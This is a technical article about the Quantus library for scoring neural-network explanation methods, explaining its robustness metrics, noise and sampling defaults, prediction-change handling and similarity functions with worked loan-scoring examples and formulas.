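# The Quantus toolkit and its robustness metrics for evaluating explanation methods

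## What Quantus is and why explanations need to be scored

Quantus is an open-source Python library that scores explanations of neural network predictions. A neural network uses thousands to billions of numerical parameters to compute an output from an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, and reading those parameters seldom shows why it produced a particular output. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore devised many methods for explaining individual predictions. These methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Quantus takes a model, inputs and explanations of the model's predictions, and scores how well the explanations meet a chosen criterion.

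One group of Quantus scores measures robustness, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. How strongly a good robustness score supports the claim that one explanation method is better than another depends on exactly what the library computes.

### What an attribution method computes

Quantus mainly evaluates attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for its importance to a model's prediction. The numbers for one input make up an explanation, also called an "attribution" or "attribution map". In an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the explanation as a heatmap over the picture.

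A model small enough to check by hand shows what the main explanation methods do. Suppose a lender scores loan applications as twice the income minus the square of the debt, with both in tens of thousands, and approves any application that scores above zero. The data also includes age, which the model ignores. An applicant with income 3, debt 2 and age 50 scores 6 − 4 = 2, so the lender approves the application. The methods are meant to measure how important income, debt and age each were to that result.

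Gradient saliency takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, and drops the sign. The rates here are 2 for income and −4 for debt, so the explanation is 2, 4 and 0. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* points out that such maps do not distinguish a pixel that supports a class from one that counts against it. Similarly, the 4 for debt no longer shows that debt lowered the score. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value and keeps the sign.

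Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, a reference input such as a black image or a row of zeros, and accumulates the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer*, give the formula, which for feature i and baseline b is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

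Gradients in deep networks can be noisy. To address this, SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient each time and averages the results.

SHAP rests on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, write the value of feature i, out of d features in a full set F, as

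$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where v(S) is the expected output when the model has only the features in S and a background distribution fills in the rest. The exact sum runs over every possible set of features, 2 to the power d in all, so a common version called KernelSHAP samples some of the sets and fits a weighted regression to them. LIME also fits a regression, but to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. Copies close to the original get more weight, and the coefficients of the fitted linear model are the explanation.

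| Attribution method | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −8 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (average over the noise) | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| LIME (small, symmetric changes) | about 2 | about −4 | about 0 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline of zeros) | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| SHAP (zeros for absent features) | 6 | −4 | 0 |

Debt ranks first in the first four rows and income ranks first in the last two. None of the rows contains a mistake, because the methods use two different but reasonable senses of "important". Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME measure how the score would respond to a small change in each column. Integrated Gradients and SHAP take the difference between this applicant's score and the score of a row of zeros, and divide it among the columns.

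### Why there is nothing to mark an explanation against

Anyone can test an image classifier by comparing its answers with labelled photographs, but explanations come with no such labels. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantus* that the field has no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation, nor agreement on which properties one should have. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 362 publications on evaluation metrics in *Unifying VXAI*, add that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation is supposed to supply. The loan example suggests that even seeing the whole model is not enough, because that model fits on one line and a reader still has to decide what "important" means before calling any row of the table correct.

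Researchers can build artificial datasets in which they control what a model has to rely on, but Nishankar and colleagues describe ground truth as rare outside such settings. Four years after the Quantus preprint, *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) still gave the lack of ground truth as the reason explanation techniques are difficult to evaluate.

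Many authors have looked at a few heatmaps and judged whether they seem sensible. Hedström and colleagues call humans "questionable judges of quality", and Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that labels a picture as a bird. If the heatmap highlights the bird, the model may have used the bird and the heatmap may show this correctly, or the model may have used the background and the heatmap may be wrong. A heatmap that highlights the background is just as ambiguous, because either the model is flawed and the heatmap is faithful, or the model is sound and the heatmap is wrong. People can't tell these cases apart by looking at the picture. Dembinsky and colleagues also report that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with cultural background, and that authors can pick flattering examples.

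Experiments support this. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged cases with and without explanations from eight versions of Shapley values. No version made the decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. This result concerns usefulness, and an explanation can describe a model correctly without helping anyone catch fraud, but it is still evidence against using a viewer's confidence to gauge quality. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) addressed correctness more directly in a controlled experiment and found that how plausible an explanation looked did not indicate how well it captured the model's decision process.

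Automatic scores can be computed without human viewers, but they do not replace human judgment. In the fraud study, standard measures such as sparsity and faithfulness were poor predictors of how clear the reviewers found an explanation.

### The library and its upkeep

Before Quantus, researchers who wanted to score explanations numerically tended to write their own tests. Hedström and colleagues complain that these tests used different parameters, preprocessing and normalisation (rescaling an explanation before comparing it), and produced different, sometimes contradictory, results. Their group, based in Berlin and Potsdam, put the existing metrics into one package with a common interface. The preprint appeared in February 2022. The journal version, *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023), was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and added Daniel Krakowczyk as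 an author.

Other packages already generated explanations, but few scored them. The preprint lists two evaluation metrics in Captum, two in AIX360 and one in TorchRay, compared with 27 in Quantus. Only one of the five metrics in those other packages, in Captum, measured robustness.

Quantus has built-in support for models in two deep learning frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its project page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, lists images, time series and tables as supported data types and text as the next addition. Users can supply finished explanations, write a function that generates them, or let Quantus call Captum, tf-explain or Zennit, which implement common attribution methods. The latest version, 0.6.0, speeds up several faithfulness metrics by processing inputs in batches. It also adds initial support for text classifiers from the HuggingFace Transformers library,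 according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*.

pepy.tech's *quantus*, a page of download statistics, dates version 0.6.0 to 21 July 2025. The Python package index PyPI showed nothing newer in October 2026. Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus*, a listing last updated in December 2025, gives the same July day for the last change to the code and counts 58 open issues. The project page still describes the library as "under active development", which these dates hardly support. Development has also leaned heavily on one person: in the statistics of Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, Anna Hedström made about half of the 1,505 recorded commits.

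Researchers still use Quantus. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) ranks it among the most comprehensive evaluation frameworks, and *NObSP* (2026) evaluates a new attribution method with two Quantus metrics. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight image models under one fixed Quantus configuration, so that differences in set-up would not affect the scores. Comparing Quantus scores across papers also requires care, because the papers may have run different versions of the code. About four in ten downloads in the quarter that pepy.tech covers were of versions older than 0.6.0.

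### Six categories of metric

The library sorts its metrics into six categories, each based on a different criterion for a good explanation. The counts below come from the 2022 preprint and the list on the current project page.

| Category | What its metrics test | 2022 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether features with high importance values have a larger effect on the model's output | 9 | 12 |
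| Robustness | Whether the explanation stays stable under slight changes to the input | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | Whether the high values fall inside a region of interest, such as a box around an object | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Whether the explanation relies on only a few features | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | How far the explanation deteriorates as, for example, the model's parameters become random | 2 | 4 |
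| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation satisfies a stated formal property | 3 | 3 |

Completeness, an axiomatic property, requires the importance values to add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. In the loan example, that difference is 2. Integrated Gradients meets the requirement because its values add up to 6 − 4 = 2, while gradient times input fails because its values add up to 6 − 8 = −2.

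*A metrics toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, the library's first project page, notes that other authors call robustness "stability" or "sensitivity" and call faithfulness "fidelity".

Localisation metrics need someone to mark the region where the evidence should be. As in the bird example, if a model does use the background, its most accurate explanations will score poorly. Most robustness metrics need no marked region or human viewer. They compare an explanation with another from the same attribution method, which makes them easy to run on almost any model and dataset.

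### Robustness and its eight metrics

Quantus defines robustness as the extent to which explanations are "stable when subject to slight perturbations of the input", assuming that the model's output "approximately stayed the same". The first project page gave the definition without this condition.

Let x be the original input and x' the perturbed input, which is x after a small change such as added noise. The model f produces the outputs f(x) and f(x'). A classifier has one output per class, and an explanation normally concerns one of them. An attribution method gives the explanations e(x) and e(x') for the two inputs.

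If the loan applicant's debt rises from 2 to 2.1, the input changes from x = (3, 2, 50) to x' = (3, 2.1, 50). Integrated Gradients gives e(x) = (6, −4, 0) and e(x') = (6, −4.41, 0), while the score falls from 2 to 1.59 and the lender still approves. With a debt of 2.5, the score would be −0.25 and the lender would refuse. The condition in the definition exists for cases like the second, where the prediction changes and a new explanation may be appropriate.

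The four robustness metrics of 2022 all look at how far the explanation moves when the input moves:

- Local Lipschitz Estimate
- Max-Sensitivity
- Avg-Sensitivity
- Continuity

Version 0.1.5 added Consistency, which estimates the probability that inputs with the same explanation have the same predicted class. Version 0.3.2 added Relative Input Stability, Relative Representation Stability and Relative Output Stability, which compare the change in the explanation with the change in the input, in the model's internal representation of it, and in the model's output, respectively. A run of the library's *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* dated December 2022 already prints the names of all eight robustness metrics, and no later release has added more.

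The first project page also uses such a score to compare two explanation methods. It computes Max-Sensitivity, for which lower is better, for a small image classifier on a batch of 24 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ten noisy copies of each digit. Gradient saliency averages 0.41 (standard deviation 0.15) and Integrated Gradients averages 0.17 (standard deviation 0.05). The page concludes that saliency "can be considered less robust" in this experimental setting. It then suggests checking whether Integrated Gradients still "wins" with a different amount of noise or number of samples, and whether it also does better on faithfulness, randomisation and localisation.

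## How Quantus perturbs an input and explains it again

Max-Sensitivity and most of the other robustness metrics in Quantus share one procedure. For a single input x, it runs as follows:

1. Take x and its explanation e(x).
2. Draw random noise and add it to x to get x'.
3. Optionally, check whether the model predicts the same class for x' as for x.
4. Run the attribution method on x' to get e(x').
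5. Use a similarity function to compute how far apart e(x) and e(x') are.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, by default until there are 200 results.
7. Reduce the 200 results to one score for x.

In the last step, Avg-Sensitivity takes the mean and Max-Sensitivity takes the largest value. Averaging the scores over many inputs gives one number for the attribution method.

For the lender's model, gradient saliency gives the applicant with income 3, debt 2 and age 50 the explanation (2, 4, 0), in which the second value is always twice the debt. Noise in income and age doesn't affect the explanation. Suppose three draws of noise change the debt to 2.1, 1.9 and 2.15. The new explanations are (2, 4.2, 0), (2, 3.8, 0) and (2, 4.3, 0), which differ from the original by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Max-Sensitivity would take the largest change, 0.3, and Avg-Sensitivity would take the mean, 0.23. Both metrics also divide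 by a norm, which this example leaves out.

The sampling comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation when the input is perturbed within a fixed radius. Testing every point in that region is impossible, so the paper estimates the maximum from random samples. The estimate can be too low, because the samples may miss the worst point, but never too high.

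### Why stored explanations are not enough

A call to Max-Sensitivity in Python looks like this:

```python
metric = quantus.MaxSensitivity(nr_samples=200, lower_bound=0.2)
scores = metric(
    model=model, x_batch=images, y_batch=classes,
    explain_func=quantus.explain,
    explain_func_kwargs={"method": "IntegratedGradients"},
)
```

The first line configures the metric. The second supplies the model, the inputs, the classes to explain and a function that produces explanations, passed as `explain_func`. According to Quantus' *Getting Started*, robustness metrics need this function because they have to recompute explanations. The metric creates the perturbed inputs when it draws the noise, so stored explanations cannot include e(x'). Someone who has only another team's saved heatmaps can therefore count the highlighted pixels but cannot measure the heatmaps' robustness.

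The function can be the built-in `quantus.explain` or one that the user writes. Users may also pass stored explanations of the original inputs in the `a_batch` argument. If they leave it out, Quantus computes those explanations too.

Supplying `a_batch` saves little time and risks a serious mistake, because the stored explanations have to come from the same attribution method as the recomputed ones. This mistake occurs twice in Quantus' *Tutorial Getting Started.ipynb*, which reports a Max-Sensitivity on 200 handwritten digits of 0.39 for gradient saliency and 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. The saliency call passes Integrated Gradients maps as e(x) but recomputes e(x') with saliency, so the 0.39 mostly measures how much the two methods differ. A later call passes saliency maps and recomputes with Integrated Gradients, which gives 0.36. Only the 0.25 comes from comparing a method with itself.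 Quantus runs both faulty calls without an error.

SmoothGrad, KernelSHAP and LIME sample randomly, so running one of them twice on the same input can give two different explanations. The robustness score then includes that randomness. Quantus's `no_perturbation` function returns the input unchanged, so using it in place of noise would show how much of a score comes from the method's own sampling.

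### The settings and their defaults

Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity have the same documented defaults for the main settings:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `nr_samples` | 200 | Number of perturbed copies of each input |
| `lower_bound` | 0.2 | With no upper bound, uniform noise lies between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| `upper_bound` | none | If the user sets it, uniform noise lies between the lower and upper bounds |
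| `abs` | off | Drops the signs of the importance values |
| `normalise` | off | Rescales each explanation before the comparison |
| `return_aggregate` | off | Returns one number for the whole batch instead of one per input |
| `return_nan_when_prediction_changes` | off | Makes a score undefined if the predicted class changes |

The name `lower_bound` is misleading when the user sets only that parameter, because the noise can then change a feature by up to that amount in either direction. If the user also sets an upper bound, `lower_bound` is the smallest value the noise can add. For example, bounds of 0.1 and 0.3 add between 0.1 and 0.3 to every pixel, which makes the whole image brighter as well as grainy.

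Quantus does not make clear which kind of noise the metrics use by default. For Avg-Sensitivity, the line of code that sets the defaults specifies uniform noise, in which every value in the range is equally likely, but the description lists Gaussian noise. For Max-Sensitivity, the same line leaves the function unset, and the description again lists Gaussian noise. The Gaussian function takes a standard deviation instead of a lower bound, so it would ignore the 0.2 setting. Its standard deviation is 0.01 unless the user changes it, while uniform noise between −0.2 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of about 0.115, more than eleven times as large. The descriptions also list `normalise` as on by default, but it is off in the code. It is safest to set all of these explicitly and report them.

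Users can replace noise with other changes, such as rotating an image (by 10 degrees by default) or shifting it (by 10 pixels). These need more care because when an object moves, an accurate heatmap should move with it, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison will count that as a change. A 10-pixel shift is also more than a third of the width of an MNIST image but less than a twentieth of the width of a typical ImageNet picture.

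Taking absolute values hides changes of sign. If a pixel's importance moves from −0.1 to 0.1, its absolute value stays the same despite the change of 0.2. Users of TensorFlow models may have no choice, since the built-in explanation function in Quantus supports only normalised absolute values for these models.

Normalisation matters most when comparing attribution methods. Without it, a method whose importance values are ten times as large will also show changes ten times as large, so the default settings can rank two methods partly by their units. When `normalise` is on, Quantus divides each explanation by its largest absolute value unless the user picks another function. This removes the units but can make a change appear under the wrong feature. In the loan example, saliency changes from (2, 4, 0) to (2, 4.2, 0) when debt rises to 2.1. After normalisation, the explanations are (0.5, 1,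 0) and (0.476, 1, 0), so the change appears under income instead of debt. An alternative function divides by the square root of the average squared importance value, which depends less on a single extreme pixel. Its documentation recommends it for comparing distances between different attribution methods.

By default, the metric returns a list with one score per input. The function `quantus.evaluate`, which runs several metrics and attribution methods together, can average each list. A reported Max-Sensitivity is therefore often an average of maxima, and a standard deviation reported with it usually measures the spread between inputs, not how much the result would vary with new noise.

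### A noise range means nothing without the scale of the input

Whether a noise bound of 0.2 is "slight" depends on the scale of the input values. Image files usually store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many programs divide them by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scale, noise of ±0.2 can change a pixel by a fifth of the range from black to white, which is plainly visible. On the 0-to-255 scale, it changes a pixel by less than 0.1 percent of the range, and the user would need a bound of 51 for the same visible effect. For many models, the program also subtracts an average from each 0-to-1 value and divides the result by a standard deviation. With the standard deviations common for ImageNet models, ±0.2 is then about 4.5 percent of the original range.

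Two researchers can therefore both report "Max-Sensitivity with a noise bound of 0.2" and have tested very different things. The documentation does not tie the default to any scale. The noise function in Quantus defaults to 0.02, but the metrics override this with 0.2. Captum's version of the metric, which also uses uniform noise, defaults to 0.02 as well.

Tabular data has the same problem within a single input, because each column has its own unit. For the loan applicant, noise of ±0.2 changes income, recorded in tens of thousands, by up to 2,000, but changes age by only about ten weeks at most. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency, the noise would change it by at most 0.2 of a unit, and the explanation would almost certainly be stable. Rescaling every column to a similar spread before running the metric avoids most of this problem.

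The total size of the perturbation also depends on the number of features, because Quantus bounds the change to each feature separately, whereas Yeh and colleagues limit the total distance between x and x'. Uniform noise of ±0.2 moves an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, a Euclidean distance of about 3.2, and a 224 by 224 colour image, with 150,528 values, about 45. For both images, nearly all the samples lie at almost the same distance from the original, because the random changes to so many pixels average out. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured this concentration in *Rethinking Robustness* and objected that such samples leave out many other images just as similar to the original. A score from the default noise therefore reflects explanations at roughly one distance from x, not at closer inputs.

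### The cost of 200 samples

Every perturbed copy requires a full run of the attribution method. Gradient saliency computes one gradient per run, so the default of 200 samples costs 200 gradients per image. Integrated Gradients is far more expensive because it approximates its integral with gradients at many points. DEEL's *integrated gradients*, a documentation page for one implementation, gives 50 points as the default. The cost of scoring one image is then

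$$200 \text{ samples} \times 50 \text{ gradients} = 10{,}000 \text{ gradients},$$

plus 50 more for the original explanation if the user has not supplied it. A thousand images need about ten million gradients. On hardware that computes a thousand per second, that takes almost three hours for one attribution method, one metric and one noise range. The prediction check adds up to 200 runs of the model per image, a small cost by comparison.

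People may use fewer samples to save computing time. The Quantus notebook with the handwritten digits uses 10, which is also Captum's default. Going from 200 samples to 10 increases the random error in Avg-Sensitivity by a factor of about 4.5, the square root of 20, but does not bias the result. Max-Sensitivity falls on average, since the largest of 10 values tends to be smaller than the largest of 200. Scores based on different numbers of samples are therefore not comparable, even if the model, images and noise range are identical. Using fewer points for Integrated Gradients also saves time, but it changes the explanation being tested.

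### When the prediction changes

If a little noise changes a model's label for a photograph from "cat" to "dog", a different explanation may be appropriate. A metric that counts the whole difference between the two explanations as instability penalises the attribution method for a weakness of the model, and would give a better score to a method that missed the change.

The comparison is also awkward because Quantus explains the same user-supplied classes before and after the perturbation. In this example, e(x') would still show the evidence for "cat", even though the model no longer predicts that class.

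Small amounts of noise can change many predictions. In one example by Kiourti and colleagues, a model misclassified about half of the noisy copies of an image when the uniform noise was ±0.05, and 85 percent when it was ±0.06. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, the model classified only about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly. These figures come from a single example and other models may be much steadier, but they show that a slight increase in noise can sharply raise the share of errors. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports a related example in which random masks changed a model's prediction although most of the image was still visible. It attributes the change to the masked images being unlike the model's training data, which can also be true of noisy images.

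Yeh and colleagues' definition does not require the prediction to stay the same after a perturbation. Quantus added a check for this in version 0.3.1, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms, and users control it with `return_nan_when_prediction_changes`. When the option is on, Quantus compares the predicted class before and after each perturbation, and if the class changes, the score for that input becomes NaN ("not a number"). When the option is off, perturbed copies count toward the score even if their predicted class changes.

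The option is off by default for Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity but on for Relative Input Stability, according to that metric's page in the Quantus documentation. Someone who runs all three with default settings may therefore average the first two over every input and the third over only some of them.

A single changed prediction is enough to make an input's score undefined, so the number of samples matters here as well. If each noisy copy of an input has probability p of changing the prediction, the score survives n samples with probability

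$$(1-p)^n .$$

When p is 1 percent, an input keeps its score about 82 percent of the time with 20 samples, but only about 13 percent of the time with 200. Taking more samples makes the remaining scores more precise but leaves fewer inputs with a score.

#### The library's own example

A Quantus tutorial computes Avg-Sensitivity for Integrated Gradients with the option off and then on, using 20 samples per image. It uses the MobileNetV2 classifier and 32 images from ImageNet-V2, a set of test photographs. The notebook displays the scores of the first ten and last ten images, and 8 of these 20 scores become NaN when the option is on. According to the tutorial, prediction changes depend heavily on the perturbation function and its settings.

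The remaining 12 scores hardly change, but their average does:

| Images displayed | Number | Average score with the option off |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction changed at least once | 8 | 0.0047 |
| Prediction never changed | 12 | 0.0074 |
| All | 20 | 0.0064 |

Dropping the 8 images raises the average from 0.0064 to 0.0074, so Integrated Gradients looks about 17 percent less robust. One might expect the average to fall, since explanations could easily be less stable where predictions are less stable. Seven of the eight dropped images had scores below 0.005, compared with one of the twelve that stayed. Twenty images are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the dropped inputs can score differently from the rest.

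The 40 percent loss is also a poor guide to other experiments. The notebook resizes the images but has no step that rescales their pixels, which would leave them between 0 and 255, while this version of MobileNetV2 expects values between −1 and 1. The model may therefore have been making poor predictions that tiny changes to the input could alter. The notebook also computes the original explanations for the predicted classes but gives the metric the dataset's labels, so e(x) and e(x') may explain different classes when the model misclassifies an image.

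#### Which inputs drop out

Inputs near a decision boundary are most at risk, because a small change can alter their predicted class. The original loan applicant stays approved even with the worst noise of ±0.2, which lowers income to 2.8, raises debt to 2.2 and leaves a score of 0.76. An applicant with income 3 and debt 2.4 has a score of only 0.24 before any noise is added, and nearly two in five draws of noise turn the approval into a refusal. With 200 samples, that applicant's robustness score is almost certain to become undefined, even though borderline applicants are among the people most likely to want an explanation.

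Losing inputs whose predictions change does limited harm to a comparison of attribution methods on one model, because whether a prediction changes depends on the model and the noise, not on the attribution method. If two methods are tested with exactly the same noise, they lose the same inputs, and the comparison is fair for the inputs that remain. If each run draws its own noise, the remaining inputs can differ, and the user should compare the methods only on inputs that remain in both runs.

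Comparisons between models are harder to fix. A model whose predictions change easily will have more inputs excluded, so its average will be based on the inputs where it is most stable. Another model may keep nearly all its inputs, including the difficult ones. The two averages then describe different sets of inputs, and reporting the share of inputs kept at least lets readers see how different those sets might be.

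Averaging the scores can also hide how many are missing. The ordinary averaging function in NumPy, the Python library that Quantus uses for its arrays, returns NaN if even one score is NaN. NumPy's `nanmean` avoids this by skipping undefined values, but it doesn't report how many it skipped. Leaving the option off avoids missing scores, but then the average includes the unfair comparisons. Running the metric both ways, as the tutorial does, at least shows how much the choice affects the result.

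### The same class can hide a different output

Even with the option on, Quantus checks only whether the predicted class stays the same, whereas its own definition, from Hedström and colleagues, assumes a nearly unchanged output. A classifier's confidence in "cat" could drop from 99 percent to 51 percent and still pass the check. The loan applicant's drop in score from 2 to 0.76 would also pass, although the approval has lost more than half of its margin. A large change in the explanation might be appropriate in both cases.

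Kiourti and colleagues propose a stricter test. They use the logit F_y, the model's raw output for the predicted class y before it becomes a probability, and count x' as similar to x only if

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(x')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|x' - x\|_2 \le \rho ,$$

where δ limits the change in the output and ρ limits the change in the input. Instead of adding noise, they train a small image-generating network for each original image to produce copies that meet these conditions and keep the same predicted class. Training takes about 46 seconds for an image of 32 by 32 pixels and about three minutes for one of 224 by 224. For a thousand of the larger images, that is some 50 hours before anyone computes an explanation.

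The strictness of the test depends on δ. Kiourti and colleagues choose a high value to cover a wide range of similar images, and the sample images in the paper use a δ of 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by almost 150, which is hard to call approximately the same output. A user could draw ordinary noise and discard every copy whose logit moves by more than a small δ. That would take less computation than training a network for each image and be closer to the definition in Quantus, but it would lose even more of the borderline inputs.

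## How the similarity of two explanations is scored

After each perturbation, a robustness metric reduces two explanations, e(x) and e(x'), to one number. Quantus has a module of twelve functions for comparing them. Each function is sensitive to some kinds of change but not others, so the choice of function can affect which attribution method appears more stable.

Suppose an attribution method produces the explanation a = (4, 2, 1, 0) for an input with four features. Two perturbed copies of the input get the explanations b = (8, 4, 2, 0) and c = (4, 2, 0, 1). In b, every value has doubled but the proportions are the same. In c, the two least important features have swapped values.

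| Measure | a and b | a and c | Closer to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 4.58 | 1.41 | c |
| Manhattan distance | 7 | 2 | c |
| Chebyshev distance | 4 | 1 | c |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.75 | 0.5 | c |
| Structural similarity (one window, constants left out) | 0.64 | 0.89 | c |
| Cosine similarity | 1 | 0.95 | b |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | 0.89 | b |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | 0.80 | b |
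| Kendall correlation | 1 | 0.67 | b |

Lower numbers mean more alike in the first four rows, and higher numbers mean more alike in the other five. The measures that rate c as closer all depend on the overall size of the values. The other four give b a perfect score because doubling every value doesn't change their results.

### Distances

Three of the functions are standard distances. With u and v for the two explanations and i for a feature, they are

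$$\text{Manhattan}=\sum_i |u_i-v_i|,\qquad \text{Euclidean}=\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i-v_i)^2},\qquad \text{Chebyshev}=\max_i |u_i-v_i| .$$

The Manhattan, Euclidean and Chebyshev distances differ in how they treat many small changes. If one pixel changes by 1, all three distances are 1. If a hundred pixels change by 0.1 each, the Manhattan distance is 10, the Euclidean is still 1 and the Chebyshev is 0.1.

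The function `difference` returns u_i − v_i for every feature, so a metric needs a norm to reduce the result to one number. By default, Max-Sensitivity and Avg-Sensitivity use `difference` followed by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squares), which gives the Euclidean distance between the two explanations.

Euclidean and Manhattan distances also grow with the number of features. If every pixel's importance changes by 0.01, the Euclidean distance is 0.28 for an MNIST digit and 2.24 for a heatmap of 224 by 224 pixels. The function `abs_difference` avoids this by taking the mean of the absolute differences, which is 0.01 in both cases. The module also has `squared_difference`, which gives more weight to large changes.

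All these functions respond to changes in scale, offset and sign, but not to how far importance moves across an image. If the one highlighted pixel in a heatmap goes dark and another lights up, the distance is the same whether the new pixel is next to the old one or in the opposite corner. The same is true of cosine similarity and the correlations. *Helper Functions*, a catalogue of comparison measures from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists one that does account for how far importance moves, the Earth Mover's Distance. It multiplies the amount of importance that has to move by the distance it moves. The Quantus module has no such function.

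### Cosine similarity and the correlations

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two explanations:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}} .$$

Multiplying either explanation by a positive number leaves the result unchanged. Reversing every sign turns 1 into −1.

Pearson correlation subtracts each explanation's mean before applying the same formula, so adding a constant to every value also leaves it unchanged. This can hide a meaningful change. For example, subtracting 2 from every value of a gives (2, 0, −1, −2), whose Pearson correlation with a is still 1, even though the second feature has lost all its importance and the last two now count against the prediction. The cosine similarity of the same pair is only 0.51.

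Spearman correlation replaces the values with their ranks and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Kendall correlation looks at every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs whose order differs between the two explanations from the number whose order agrees, and divides by the total number of pairs. When a changes to c, five of the six pairs keep their order, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. (Tied values need a correction.)

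Both rank correlations depend only on the order of the values. They give a perfect score when explanation a changes to (100, 2, 1, 0), although the first feature's share of the total rises from 57 to 97 percent. If an explanation has both positive and negative values, they also rank a strongly negative feature lowest, below features that hardly matter. All three correlations are undefined if every value in an explanation is the same, as in a heatmap of zeros.

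### Structural similarity and the Lipschitz ratio

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing. It combines the means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_uv of two images:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,v)=\frac{(2\mu_u\mu_v+C_1)(2\sigma_{uv}+C_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_v^2+C_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_v^2+C_2)} .$$

The score is 1 for identical images and can be negative when the covariance is negative. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the division stable. Without the constants, the terms for the means and the variation are both 0.8 for a and b, so the score is 0.64. SSIM therefore penalises a change of scale that does not affect the correlations.

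Spatial structure affects the SSIM score only because standard implementations compute SSIM in small windows across the image and average the results. The formula itself doesn't use pixel positions. Moving a highlighted spot within a window can change that window's score less than moving it out of the window. In a table, the windows would depend on the arbitrary order of the columns, so SSIM suits images much better.

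The constants can also distort the score, because their usual values are chosen for a certain range of pixel values. If they are set for values from 0 to 1, but the importance values average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.001, an explanation compared with a copy that has every sign reversed still scores about 0.996. The Quantus documentation does not specify which range its function is set for, so users should test the function on explanations they know to be different.

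The last function, `lipschitz_constant`, takes four arrays instead of two:

$$\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert} .$$

The Local Lipschitz Estimate, one of the eight robustness metrics, is based on the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input, with a small number added to the divisor to avoid division by zero. If noise of size 2 produced b and noise of size 0.5 produced c, the ratios would be 2.29 and 2.83, so b would count as more stable even though it is farther from a. The ratio still depends on the units of the explanation, since multiplying all importance values by ten also multiplies the ratio by ten.

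### Why raw distances favour small values

Suppose one attribution method's explanation changes from a to c, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. A second method works on a scale a hundred times smaller, and its explanation changes from (0.04, 0.02, 0.01, 0) to (0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0). Its most important feature has dropped to third place, but the distance is only 0.042, so the second method looks 33 times as stable on raw distance. A method that returned zero for every feature would get a perfect score, because the distance would always be 0.

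When `normalise` is on, Quantus divides each explanation by its largest absolute value, which reverses the result. The first method now has a distance of 0.35 and the second has 1.06. Another library for scoring attribution methods, attribench, also rescales explanations before it computes its version of Max-Sensitivity.

Dividing by the maximum removes real changes in size along with the units. Both a and b become (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0), so their distance falls from 4.58 to 0. Integrated Gradients values add up to a difference in the model's output, so if they all double, that difference has doubled too.

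A metric can keep that information by dividing the distance by the size of the original explanation, as the robustness metric in MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning framework, does. In the example, the relative change is 1.00 from a to b and 0.31 from a to c. The score still reflects the doubling from a to b, but a method can no longer improve its score by using smaller units. An explanation of all zeros gets an undefined score instead of a perfect one.

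Some researchers instead scale the values to add up to one, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) does before comparing images. Signed values can add up to nearly zero, and dividing by that total would inflate them. Taking absolute values first prevents this.

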